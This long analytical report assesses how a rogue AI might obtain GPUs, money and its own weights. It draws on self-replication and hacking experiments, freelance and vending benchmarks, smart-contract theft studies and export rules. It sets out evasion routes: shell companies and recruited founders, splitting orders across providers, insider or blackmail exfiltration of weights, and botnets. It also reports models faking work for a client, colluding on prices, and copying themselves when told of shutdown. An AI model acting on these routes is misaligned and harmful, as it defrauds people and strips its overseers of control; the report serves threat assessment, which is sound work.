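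Clippy is at the other extreme. Gwern lets it rent as much compute as its money will buy, but spending $50 million in an hour would mean renting 17 million H100s. That is more than 300 times the size of a 50,000-chip cluster that SpaceX has been trying to rent out. Clippy would run out of GPUs to rent long before it had spent that much.

### Whether there are enough GPUs to rent

Even an AI with money may be unable to rent enough compute because other customers have already taken it. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out in early 2026, and customers who already had GPUs wouldn't give them up despite rising prices. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

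In October 2026, 34 providers were advertising H100 GPUs for rent by the hour. An AI that needed only one or two servers would have had plenty of companies to try, though an advertised price doesn't guarantee that a GPU is available.

Large blocks of compute do come up for rent. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* covers a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic won't renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. SpaceX, which owns them, is looking for a new tenant at around $5 per GPU-hour, or about $2.2 billion a year for the whole cluster.

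Renting 200,000 H100s would cost an AI about $430 million a month, nearly half of the roughly $920 million that Google reportedly pays SpaceX each month for compute. A compute provider has few customers that large and probably knows them well, so a company that nobody had heard of could hardly place such an order without attracting attention. Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost about $4.3 million a month, which a well-funded AI start-up could plausibly spend.

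An AI that can raise the money could probably rent hundreds of GPUs, and perhaps a few thousand if it used a convincing front company. Renting hundreds of thousands would make it one of the industry's most conspicuous customers.

### What a provider has to know about its customers

An AI that needs only a few GPUs may be able to rent them without identifying itself. As mentioned earlier, one person rented three H100 servers without identity checks, and some cloud services accept cryptocurrency. But it isn't clear how common such providers are or how many GPUs they would rent to an anonymous customer.

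Until recently, US export law mostly didn't cover rentals of computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it had advised that these restrictions didn't apply to renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could therefore try to rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop this workaround.

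The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a large amount of compute to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

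The threshold is high, equal to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to one data centre or to several that share their work.

To enforce this, BIS wants suppliers to look at the data centre's own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

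This could make renting harder for an AI behind a shell company. Data centres have a new reason to question an order for 2,000 GPUs from a customer with no traceable owner, because that customer might have a Chinese parent. But an AI that rents 64 GPUs to run one copy of itself is far below the threshold, and it could spread a larger order across unrelated providers.

The AI might also recruit someone to found a fake start-up, as Wijk suggested, so that the provider has a real owner to identify. If the founder is an American with an American company, the provider can answer BIS's question truthfully, because the answer depends on where the company's owners are and very little on who makes its decisions.

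Wijk also thought an AI might put machines in countries with looser rules. BIS has made this somewhat harder by requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the US can qualify for an exception.

The rule may not last in its current form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Even if the rule survives, it isn't a general identity check for cloud customers. A government that wanted to stop an AI from renting compute would need a rule that also covers small orders and domestic customers.

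### Whether an AI could manage the rental

To use rented GPUs, an AI has to open an account, pay for it, install a model and keep it running. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests an AI's ability to get resources, copy weights out of a developer's systems, install a model on new machines, and keep it running there.

In the main result from Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 types of task. This standard is generous because a model can meet it while failing 93% of the time, if the tries are independent.

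A model can make ten attempts at installing software, but it may not get ten attempts at an identity check, because a provider may block a customer whose first documents look fake. RepliBench also scores the tasks separately, so a model could do well on most of them and still be unable to rent a server from start to finish.

Models have improved quickly since the first tests. Their scores on the Institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously over the same period.

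An experiment by Pan and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to the conditions on a rented server. They gave an agent a login to a second machine, which gave it direct access, as a paying customer would have. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model that is also open-weight, and it copied itself to the second machine in 70% of attempts. It didn't have to find the machine, pay for it or persuade anyone to rent it out.

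### Hacking a server with GPUs

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could seize compute by breaking into a server and leaving a working copy of a model on it. Earlier experiments had either given the agent access to the target machine or tested its hacking separately.

In the main setup, the agent ran on one simulated machine and a website ran on another. The researchers had built the website with a single common security flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. They told the agent the website's address and instructed it to break in, find login details for the server and install a copy of the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. They ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, instructions and flaws.

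The table shows results for seven of the models on the first target. It leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
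| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, while GPT-5, which came out seven months earlier, never did.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their developers keep their weights private. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore shows how well a leading model can set up another model on a hacked server.

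Claude's improvement also had little to do with hacking. Opus 4 took over the server in every run, but it copied the weights across in only 8 of 36 and got the copy working in 2. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 and got the copy working in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4. An AI would also have to transfer and start a model on a rented server, so this rise is evidence that models are getting better at using compute however they get it.

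Counting refusals as failures would lower the success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its rate would be 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for a takeover scenario, since an AI that had decided to hack a server wouldn't refuse its own plan. But the researchers told these agents to hack a server, so the experiment measures whether the models can do it and doesn't show whether they would choose to try.

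Other work gives some reason to think AI models might misuse computing access they have been given. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate, without needing to break in, when they controlled a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running.

The copies could also hack further machines. In one experiment, the researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a different security flaw on each of the last three. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the first server and then left it alone. It broke into the second server and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third, and so on. The chain reached the fourth server after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

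One successful chain doesn't show how often a chain would succeed. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, starting each stage from a working copy. If the stages are independent, an attempt at all three would succeed about one time in a thousand. A real agent could improve its odds by trying again after a failure, but every attempt would give somebody another chance to notice.

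Real servers would be harder to hack than the ones in the test. The test websites had no firewall or intrusion detection, and each stored login details for the server itself where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The agent also knew where its target was. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into, since only a small fraction of the servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs.

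*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models available by the end of January 2026 could quickly solve easy and moderately difficult hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long-range planning or complex analysis of compiled software. They were also poor at changing course after a mistake. Newer models have probably moved past some of these limits, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a real company with defences, in July.

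Hacking saves little money, though, for an AI that wants only a few GPUs. A server that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the two H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs rent for $5 to $8. An AI with even a small income could pay that and avoid the risk of getting caught on somebody else's machine. Hacking makes more sense for an AI that has no money yet, can't pass an identity check or wants to spread faster than its income allows.

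### What a botnet could run

The largest botnet Steinhardt considers plausible would in theory equal up to 100,000 H100s. But he estimates that only a thousandth of that compute would be usable for running one big model. That leaves the equivalent of 100 H100s, which an AI could rent for about $300 an hour.

Large data centres have far more compute than such a botnet. By the same calculation, a single cluster of 50,000 H200s that Anthropic has been leasing from SpaceX equals about 500 such botnets, since an H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as an H100. Sen reports that Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for compute through 2029, with payments expected to reach $3.1 billion a month. At $5 per GPU-hour, that monthly payment would rent about 850,000 H200s.

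A botnet could provide more usable compute if the AI ran small models. According to Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B are small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card. A hacked gaming computer with such a card could run a whole copy, so it wouldn't spend most of its time waiting for data from other machines. The botnet's usable compute would then be equivalent to somewhere between 100 and 100,000 H100s, though probably well below 100,000, because most of the phones, webcams and office computers in a botnet couldn't hold even a small model.

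Such a botnet could still do damage. Qwen3.6-27B left a working copy on the test server as often as GPT-5.4 did, so thousands of copies might be able to find and attack poorly protected machines. But a takeover would also require planning, deception and perhaps new weapons, and the experiment gives no evidence that a model of this size could manage those. An AI might use a small model for simple work and a larger one for hard problems, but the larger one would still need a data centre.

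Scattered machines are even less suitable for training. When many GPUs train a model together, they repeatedly exchange updates that can be about as large as the model itself. Qwen3.5-122B's weights are about 119 gigabytes. A fast link in an AI data centre, at 400 gigabits per second, could send that in under three seconds, while a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take about 13 hours. Engineers can compress the updates and send them less often, but a botnet would have to overcome an enormous gap in speed to train a model that rivals those companies train in a single building.

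The training of Clippy's successor is one of the least convincing steps in any of the scenarios, because the billion hacked devices would spend most of their time waiting for one another. The physics model in Steinhardt's scenario is more realistic because it takes GPUs from data centres.

An AI that wanted to seize compute on a large scale would also have to get into those data centres, where the theft would be hard to hide. At SpaceX's price, 1,000 stolen GPUs would cost their owner $120,000 a day in lost rent, and in a market as tight as that of early 2026, a customer would be waiting for them. An AI could take idle GPUs for short periods or disguise its work as somebody else's, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as it needed the compute.

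An AI could get compute more easily if the compute's owner had already given it access. U3 can divert huge amounts of compute because it already runs on OpenEye's GPUs and controls what the engineers see. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute, which would rent about 1.5 million H100s for a year at the November price. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI gets to use the company's compute by continuing to work there. On the evidence so far, no AI could get that much compute by renting under a false name or by hacking home computers.

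## Whether an AI could earn enough money or would have to steal it

An AI that rents 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour needs about $35 million a year. It could earn the money lawfully, get it through fraud that breaches no computer system, or steal it by breaking into one. Most of the scenarios that explain where the money comes from include a source that needs no break-in. But a real AI would have to compete for clients, a difficulty that a fictional scenario can leave out.

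### Freelance work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how many real freelance jobs AI agents can do well enough to get paid. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, ranging from audio editing to architecture. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Half cost $200 or less, but some expensive ones raise the average to $632.60. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's and accept it.

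The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen* (2026), a Dutch news report, puts Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, at 41.3% on 10 November. No other model had passed 22%.

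Attempts cost money too, so the testers cap what an agent can spend on each project. The table compares that cap with what an average attempt would earn if a model succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The last row assumes that Fable 5.2 had the same cap as Fable 5.

| Model | Projects completed | Average revenue per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
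| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $261 | $150 |

Agents don't always spend up to the cap, so some of the earlier models might have made a small profit. Fable 5.2 is the first that would clearly make one. To make a profit of $35 million in a year, it would have to attempt about 860 projects a day.

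Fable 5.2 would earn only $83 on average from a $200 project, so it would lose money if it spent the full $150. An agent could do better by choosing projects that take people longer, because these usually pay more and the Center for AI Safety found that models don't succeed at them less often.

Agents are worse at judging which of their finished work to hand in. The Center built an AI judge to replace its human judges, and it approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had approved 6.3%. An agent that overrated its own work in the same way would send clients a lot of work they would reject. Even Fable 5.2 would disappoint nearly six clients in ten, and a freelancer with that record would soon have trouble getting hired.

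The index also doesn't test whether an AI can get hired. Each agent gets a finished brief and all the files it needs, and the index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to testing a whole job by giving models their research group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, far above the 17.9% and 20.8% they got on the Remote Labor Index. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since Epoch's rubric gave partial credit, while a client is unlikely to pay for work that is only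 partly right.

An AI would need much less than $35 million to keep just one copy of itself running. If it was as good as Fable 5.2 and its weights took up five terabytes, its GPUs would cost between $1.7 million and $2.5 million a year, and it would break even at 18 to 26 average projects a day. The GPUs could probably handle several projects at once, but the AI would need a new client roughly every hour.

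### Running a business

An AI could also run its own business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark of the same name, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It also has to handle late deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

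Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has also had models compete against each other. Claude Opus 5 finished one such contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). About 3,100 machines that did as well would bring in $35 million a year. Models have room to improve. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) reports that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the ordinary version of the test.

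The cost of running the model could use up much of this income. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at the $100 per million tokens quoted in the agent's instructions. Opus 5 made little profit unless the simulation had already deducted this charge.

Running real vending machines is a harder test of whether an AI can earn money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven that the company had installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices, and can pay Andon Labs to help with orders and refill the machines.

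In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money at first and did better in a second phase. But IntuitionLabs points out that the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles at once, so nobody can tell which changes helped. The agents in these trials also had a cooperative company to do the tasks that software can't. A rogue AI would have to find its own helpers and keep them from asking too many questions.

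### Claims of agents that support themselves

A blog-writing agent reportedly made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 posts. The earnings figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, which Qu and colleagues cite. If the figure is right, about 3,400 such agents would gross $35 million a year.

An agent that earns $200 a week and costs a dollar an hour to run would keep $32 a week. It would take about 21,000 such agents to clear $35 million in a year, and at the original agent's rate they would publish 42 million posts a week. That agent earned about ten cents a post, and advertisers are unlikely to keep paying that rate for so many more posts.

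The chatbot Truth Terminal looks far more successful. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) recounts how the chatbot received a cryptocurrency wallet containing a novelty coin called GOAT and promoted the coin until its holdings were worth more than $1 million. But the chatbot was given the coins, and their value depended on other people wanting them. An agent that sold that many to pay a cloud provider could push down the price.

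Industry figures should be treated with similar caution. Tokens linked to AI agents were once worth more than $70 billion in total, but that measures what speculators would pay for the tokens, not what the agents earned. The head of Tether, which issues a digital currency, has predicted that a trillion AI agents will use cryptocurrency, and his company would profit if they used its coin. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found no careful measurement of one agent's revenue and costs together, and none of these claims provides one.

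### Fraud that breaches no system

Fraud already brings in far more than the $35 million an AI would need to rent 2,000 GPUs. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, mostly from fraud, and $35 million is about 0.2% of that. The total includes some losses from computer break-ins, and it is weak evidence of how much an AI could take. But another $35 million in losses would be hard to notice in the statistics.

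Current models sometimes deceive the people they work for without being asked to. One project in the Remote Labor Index required a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

In the vending contest, the models began coordinating their prices when they learned that they would compete on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real companies can be prosecuted for fixing prices, but price fixing doesn't require breaking into anything. Neither case shows a model planning to defraud people for a living, but both suggest that an agent under pressure to make money might break the law.

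Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme after its owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The scheme runs on a smart contract, a program that can hold money and pay it out automatically. The program is stored on a blockchain, a shared record copied across many computers, so nobody can easily delete it. Victims send their money voluntarily, and the program could keep collecting it after somebody shut down the agent.

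The example is invented, but the same kind of scheme works for human fraudsters. An AI could have an advantage because it can talk to thousands of people at once, though any of them could complain to a bank or the police. Better computer security would do little to prevent such fraud, since it doesn't require breaking into anyone's computer. Banks would do more to prevent it by stopping suspicious payments.

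### Theft from smart contracts

In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and tested the agents on simulated blockchains. Together, ten models found working attacks on 207 of the contracts, stealing $550.1 million in simulated funds.

The models might have read about the older attacks during training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took at most $4.6 million from contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. That would rent 2,000 GPUs for about seven weeks. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value, so an AI that relied on thefts like these could wait a long time for a big one.

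These contracts were easier targets than a thief would normally have, because each had a known flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 for the whole search, which left a profit of $109 per successful attack. By comparison, Fable 5.2 would make a profit of about $111 on an average freelance attempt.

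Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the funds exposed by the other flaw and returned them to their owners.

These models are now about a year old, and newer ones would probably steal more. The simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, though Xiao and colleagues expected that growth to level off. But each agent started with a million coins of the blockchain's own currency, which on Ethereum would have been worth more than a billion dollars at 2025 prices. An AI with no money might be unable to carry out some of the same attacks.

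Some of this may not count as intrusion. One of the newly found flaws let anyone create extra tokens for themselves through a public function, which is closer to counterfeiting, like Clippy's coins. The other let a stranger withdraw fees that belonged to someone else, which is closer to intrusion, even though the program let anyone make the request.

Human thieves have taken much larger sums. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, enough to pay for 2,000 GPUs for more than 40 years. The FBI blamed North Korea. In November, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

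Xiao and colleagues conclude that current AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. This covers only part of cryptocurrency theft, because they excluded attacks that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people. It also assumes that somebody points the agents at the right contracts. When the agents searched 2,849 contracts that nobody had preselected, they found flaws in two.

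### Large thefts and small earnings

The table shows how much of each activity an AI would need to get $35 million.

| Source of money | What it brings in | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blog-writing agents | $10,400 a year each, before costs | 3,400 agents |
| Freelance projects at the index's average price | $632.60 each, before costs | 55,000 completed projects |
| Vending machines that do as well as Opus 5's | $11,182 a year each | 3,100 machines |
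| Attacks on newer smart contracts | $109 each, after costs | 321,000 attacks |
| Thefts the size of Balancer's | $120 million each | Less than a third of one |

Of the items in the table, only a large theft could cover the whole cost at once. Small thefts are a poor substitute for work, since an AI would have to search more than a thousand contracts to make as much profit as it could from one freelance attempt.

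An AI that stole money would have to spend it while people were looking for it. The victim of a $120 million theft has a strong reason to hire investigators, and most blockchains show every payment publicly. A company that rents out 2,000 GPUs will also want to know who is paying. An AI that had earned its money through a real business could show the company its invoices and customers, but one that had stolen it would need a false explanation that held up for as long as it rented the machines.

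An AI might do both, stealing a small amount to pay for its first server and earning money honestly after that. Under the removal test, that theft would be replaceable if the AI could have started with freelance work. But an AI that escapes with no money can't freelance until it has a machine to run on, so its first few hundred dollars may matter more than the later millions.

### Holding and spending the money

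The law doesn't treat software as a person, so an AI can't open a bank account in its own name. But it can use a cryptocurrency wallet to control money it doesn't legally own.

It is also getting easier for agents to spend money with their owners' permission. Marino and Juels list card networks and payment companies that let agents buy things on a customer's behalf. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers tools that give an agent its own wallet. A payment standard called x402 lets a website charge an agent for each request in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that keep a steady value, usually one dollar. An owner who sets up a wallet for an agent can limit what the agent spends from it, but that limit doesn't cover a wallet the agent has secretly created for itself.

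Marino and Juels argue that nobody can freeze a blockchain account or reverse a payment, so some harm from agents with cryptocurrency may be impossible to prevent. But they note that the companies behind USDC and Tether, two major stablecoins, can freeze funds, and that operators have rolled back the Ethereum blockchain at least once. They add that exchanges that follow the rules identify customers who turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and that investigators can then use the public record of payments to help trace it.

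These controls can be evaded, however. Some exchanges barely check their customers, other services hide where coins came from, and criminals launder money through stablecoins even though the issuers can freeze them. A freeze works only if somebody identifies the stolen money before the thief spends it. An AI that pays a cloud provider directly in cryptocurrency may never need an exchange, though investigators could then look for the AI at the provider.

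Earned money is less likely to be frozen than stolen money, but an AI without legal personhood has trouble collecting it because it can't sue a client who refuses to pay. Marino and Juels point out that a smart contract could pay automatically once set conditions are met, so neither side would have to trust the other. A company could also use such a contract to sell compute without learning that its customer was an AI.

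This would work better for buying than for selling. Software can measure how many hours a GPU ran, but it can't yet determine whether a logo or a floor plan is good enough, which is why the Remote Labor Index still needs human judges. An AI that sold such work would still depend on the client's honesty, or on a freelance platform that settles disputes and asks freelancers to identify themselves.

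Qu and colleagues discuss changing the law so that an AI agent could be a limited legal person, much as a company is. A court could then fine the agent, order it to stop or make it carry insurance, though a rogue AI would be unlikely to register as a legal person. They worry that developers would use the agent's legal status to escape blame for what it did, so they would keep developers and anyone else who benefits liable too. They would also let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds.

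An AI could more easily hire a person to open a bank account, much like Wijk's start-up founders, and spend its earnings on ordinary cloud services. But that person would legally own the money, and the AI could not go to court if they kept it.

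## Whether an AI would have to steal its own weights

An AI with $35 million can rent 2,000 GPUs for a year, but it cannot buy a model's weights at any price if the developer refuses to sell them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such models closed-weight. Outsiders can use them only through interfaces the developer controls.

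For a closed model to run outside its developer's systems, either the model or a person with access has to copy the weights out. Otherwise, the AI has to pursue its goals without a copy of itself on machines it controls.

### Getting the file out

A theft of weights is easier to miss than a theft of money, because the original file stays where it was. The developer's best chance of detecting the theft is to notice the transfer. A five-terabyte file takes under two minutes to send over a fast data-centre link, and about 11 hours at one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 46 days. A compressed copy would take less time.

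An AI could sometimes copy its own weights without an intrusion. If it runs its developer's experiments, it may already have permission to open the weights, and sending them elsewhere would be a misuse of that access. Without permission, it would have to break in, so the need for intrusion depends partly on how the developer sets up its internal permissions.

An insider could also carry the weights out, as U3's informant does in Clymer's story. This wouldn't require computer intrusion if the AI persuaded or blackmailed an employee into copying a file the employee was allowed to open.

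A private handover gives the AI one hidden copy. A public leak is more permanent, since people can keep redistributing the file, but it lets researchers study the model for weaknesses.

### Copying itself once it has the weights

A model that has its weights and a machine to put them on needs only modest skill to copy itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems, each a language model with a program that let it run commands on a computer. They gave each system login details for a second machine and told it to replicate itself there, without explaining how.

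The system had to log in, transfer its weights and code, install the necessary software and start the copy. The researchers had deliberately left some packages off the software list, so the system also had to work out which ones were missing. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, including the Qwen2.5-32B agent mentioned earlier, succeeded seven times each, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. None of them had to break in to get their weights, which were already in a folder on the first machine because Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models that they could run themselves. The second machine was a container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine, on the same physical server, so the experiment didn't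 test whether an AI could move terabytes across the internet unnoticed.

In another trial, a system read a notice that its developers would permanently shut it down and replace it with a newer version, and it copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues describe this as escape without explicit instructions, but they had told the system to try to keep itself running during the upgrade, which is close to asking it to copy itself.

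Closed models can do this kind of work too, but without access to their own weights they have to install another model, as Claude and GPT did in Palisade's experiments.

### Working through the developer's servers

An AI can act in the outside world without moving its weights. It can keep its plans, passwords and money on a rented server and pay for access to the developer's model, as in one version of Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agent.

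The AI keeps nearly all of the public model's ability this way but gains very little independence. Pan and colleagues point out that if OpenAI shut down the server for its o1 model, every copy of an agent built on it would stop too. Running more copies on more rented servers would therefore not make the AI harder to switch off.

The AI also loses secrecy, because the developer receives every question and produces every answer. AISI lists safeguards that developers can use when they control access, including monitoring use, filtering dangerous requests, banning users and withdrawing the model. An AI could spread its work over many accounts so that each looked ordinary. But the developer could still retrain the model for unrelated reasons, and the new version might refuse to continue the plan or report it.

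An AI that stays inside its developer has more resources than one that escapes, including the company's compute and perhaps unreleased models. But it is also watched by the people most likely to recognise what it is doing. In an early 2026 assessment, METR found that agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating.

Its position is also temporary, since developers replace their models every few months. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves this problem by designing Agent-5 to share its goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a test question based on that story. The model can choose to give its successor its own values while making the successor look aligned. The question tests whether a model would do this, not whether it could.

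### Running an open-weight model instead

Running an open-weight model on rented GPUs gives an AI secrecy and control that it wouldn't get from paid access to a hosted model. The developer can't take back the weights once they are released, and AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. An AI on a small budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek did not get as far in the attack.

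The main drawback of using an open-weight model instead is that it is less capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons, and AISI made its own for hacking.

| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
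|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, average from January 2026 to late May | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

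The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an AI that ran Kimi could face opponents with a larger lead than this.

A few months can make a large difference. Epoch AI compares the average gap in general ability between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In freelance work, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November. If open models were also four months behind at that work, an AI using one would complete little more than a third as many projects as its best closed competitor, and would still have to match that competitor's prices.

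The gap in hacking ability may be more serious than its length suggests. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but in April two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

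During this time, defenders can use a better model to find and fix flaws before a rogue AI's model is good enough to exploit them. But a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A rogue AI running on an open model could therefore do plenty of damage, but it would find it much harder to overpower companies and governments that had better models and far more compute.

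An AI that hid on home computers would fall further behind the leading models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs lagged the leading models by up to a year.

The gap could narrow or widen. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so it had narrowed by mid-2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall up to nine months behind. It cites tighter US rules on renting chips and closed developers' efforts to prevent distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

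### Whether another model would serve the AI's goals

An open-weight model comes with habits and perhaps goals from its own training. This might not matter if the AI's goal concerns the outside world; another model could, for example, collect physics facts just as Steinhardt's does. An AI whose goals included its own survival would gain little by putting a different model in control, unless that model later helped it get its weights out.

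The AI could give the open model instructions. Such models do little to resist harmful requests. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again. But a model that follows the AI's instructions may also follow someone else's, and no written plan covers every situation that might come up over several years.

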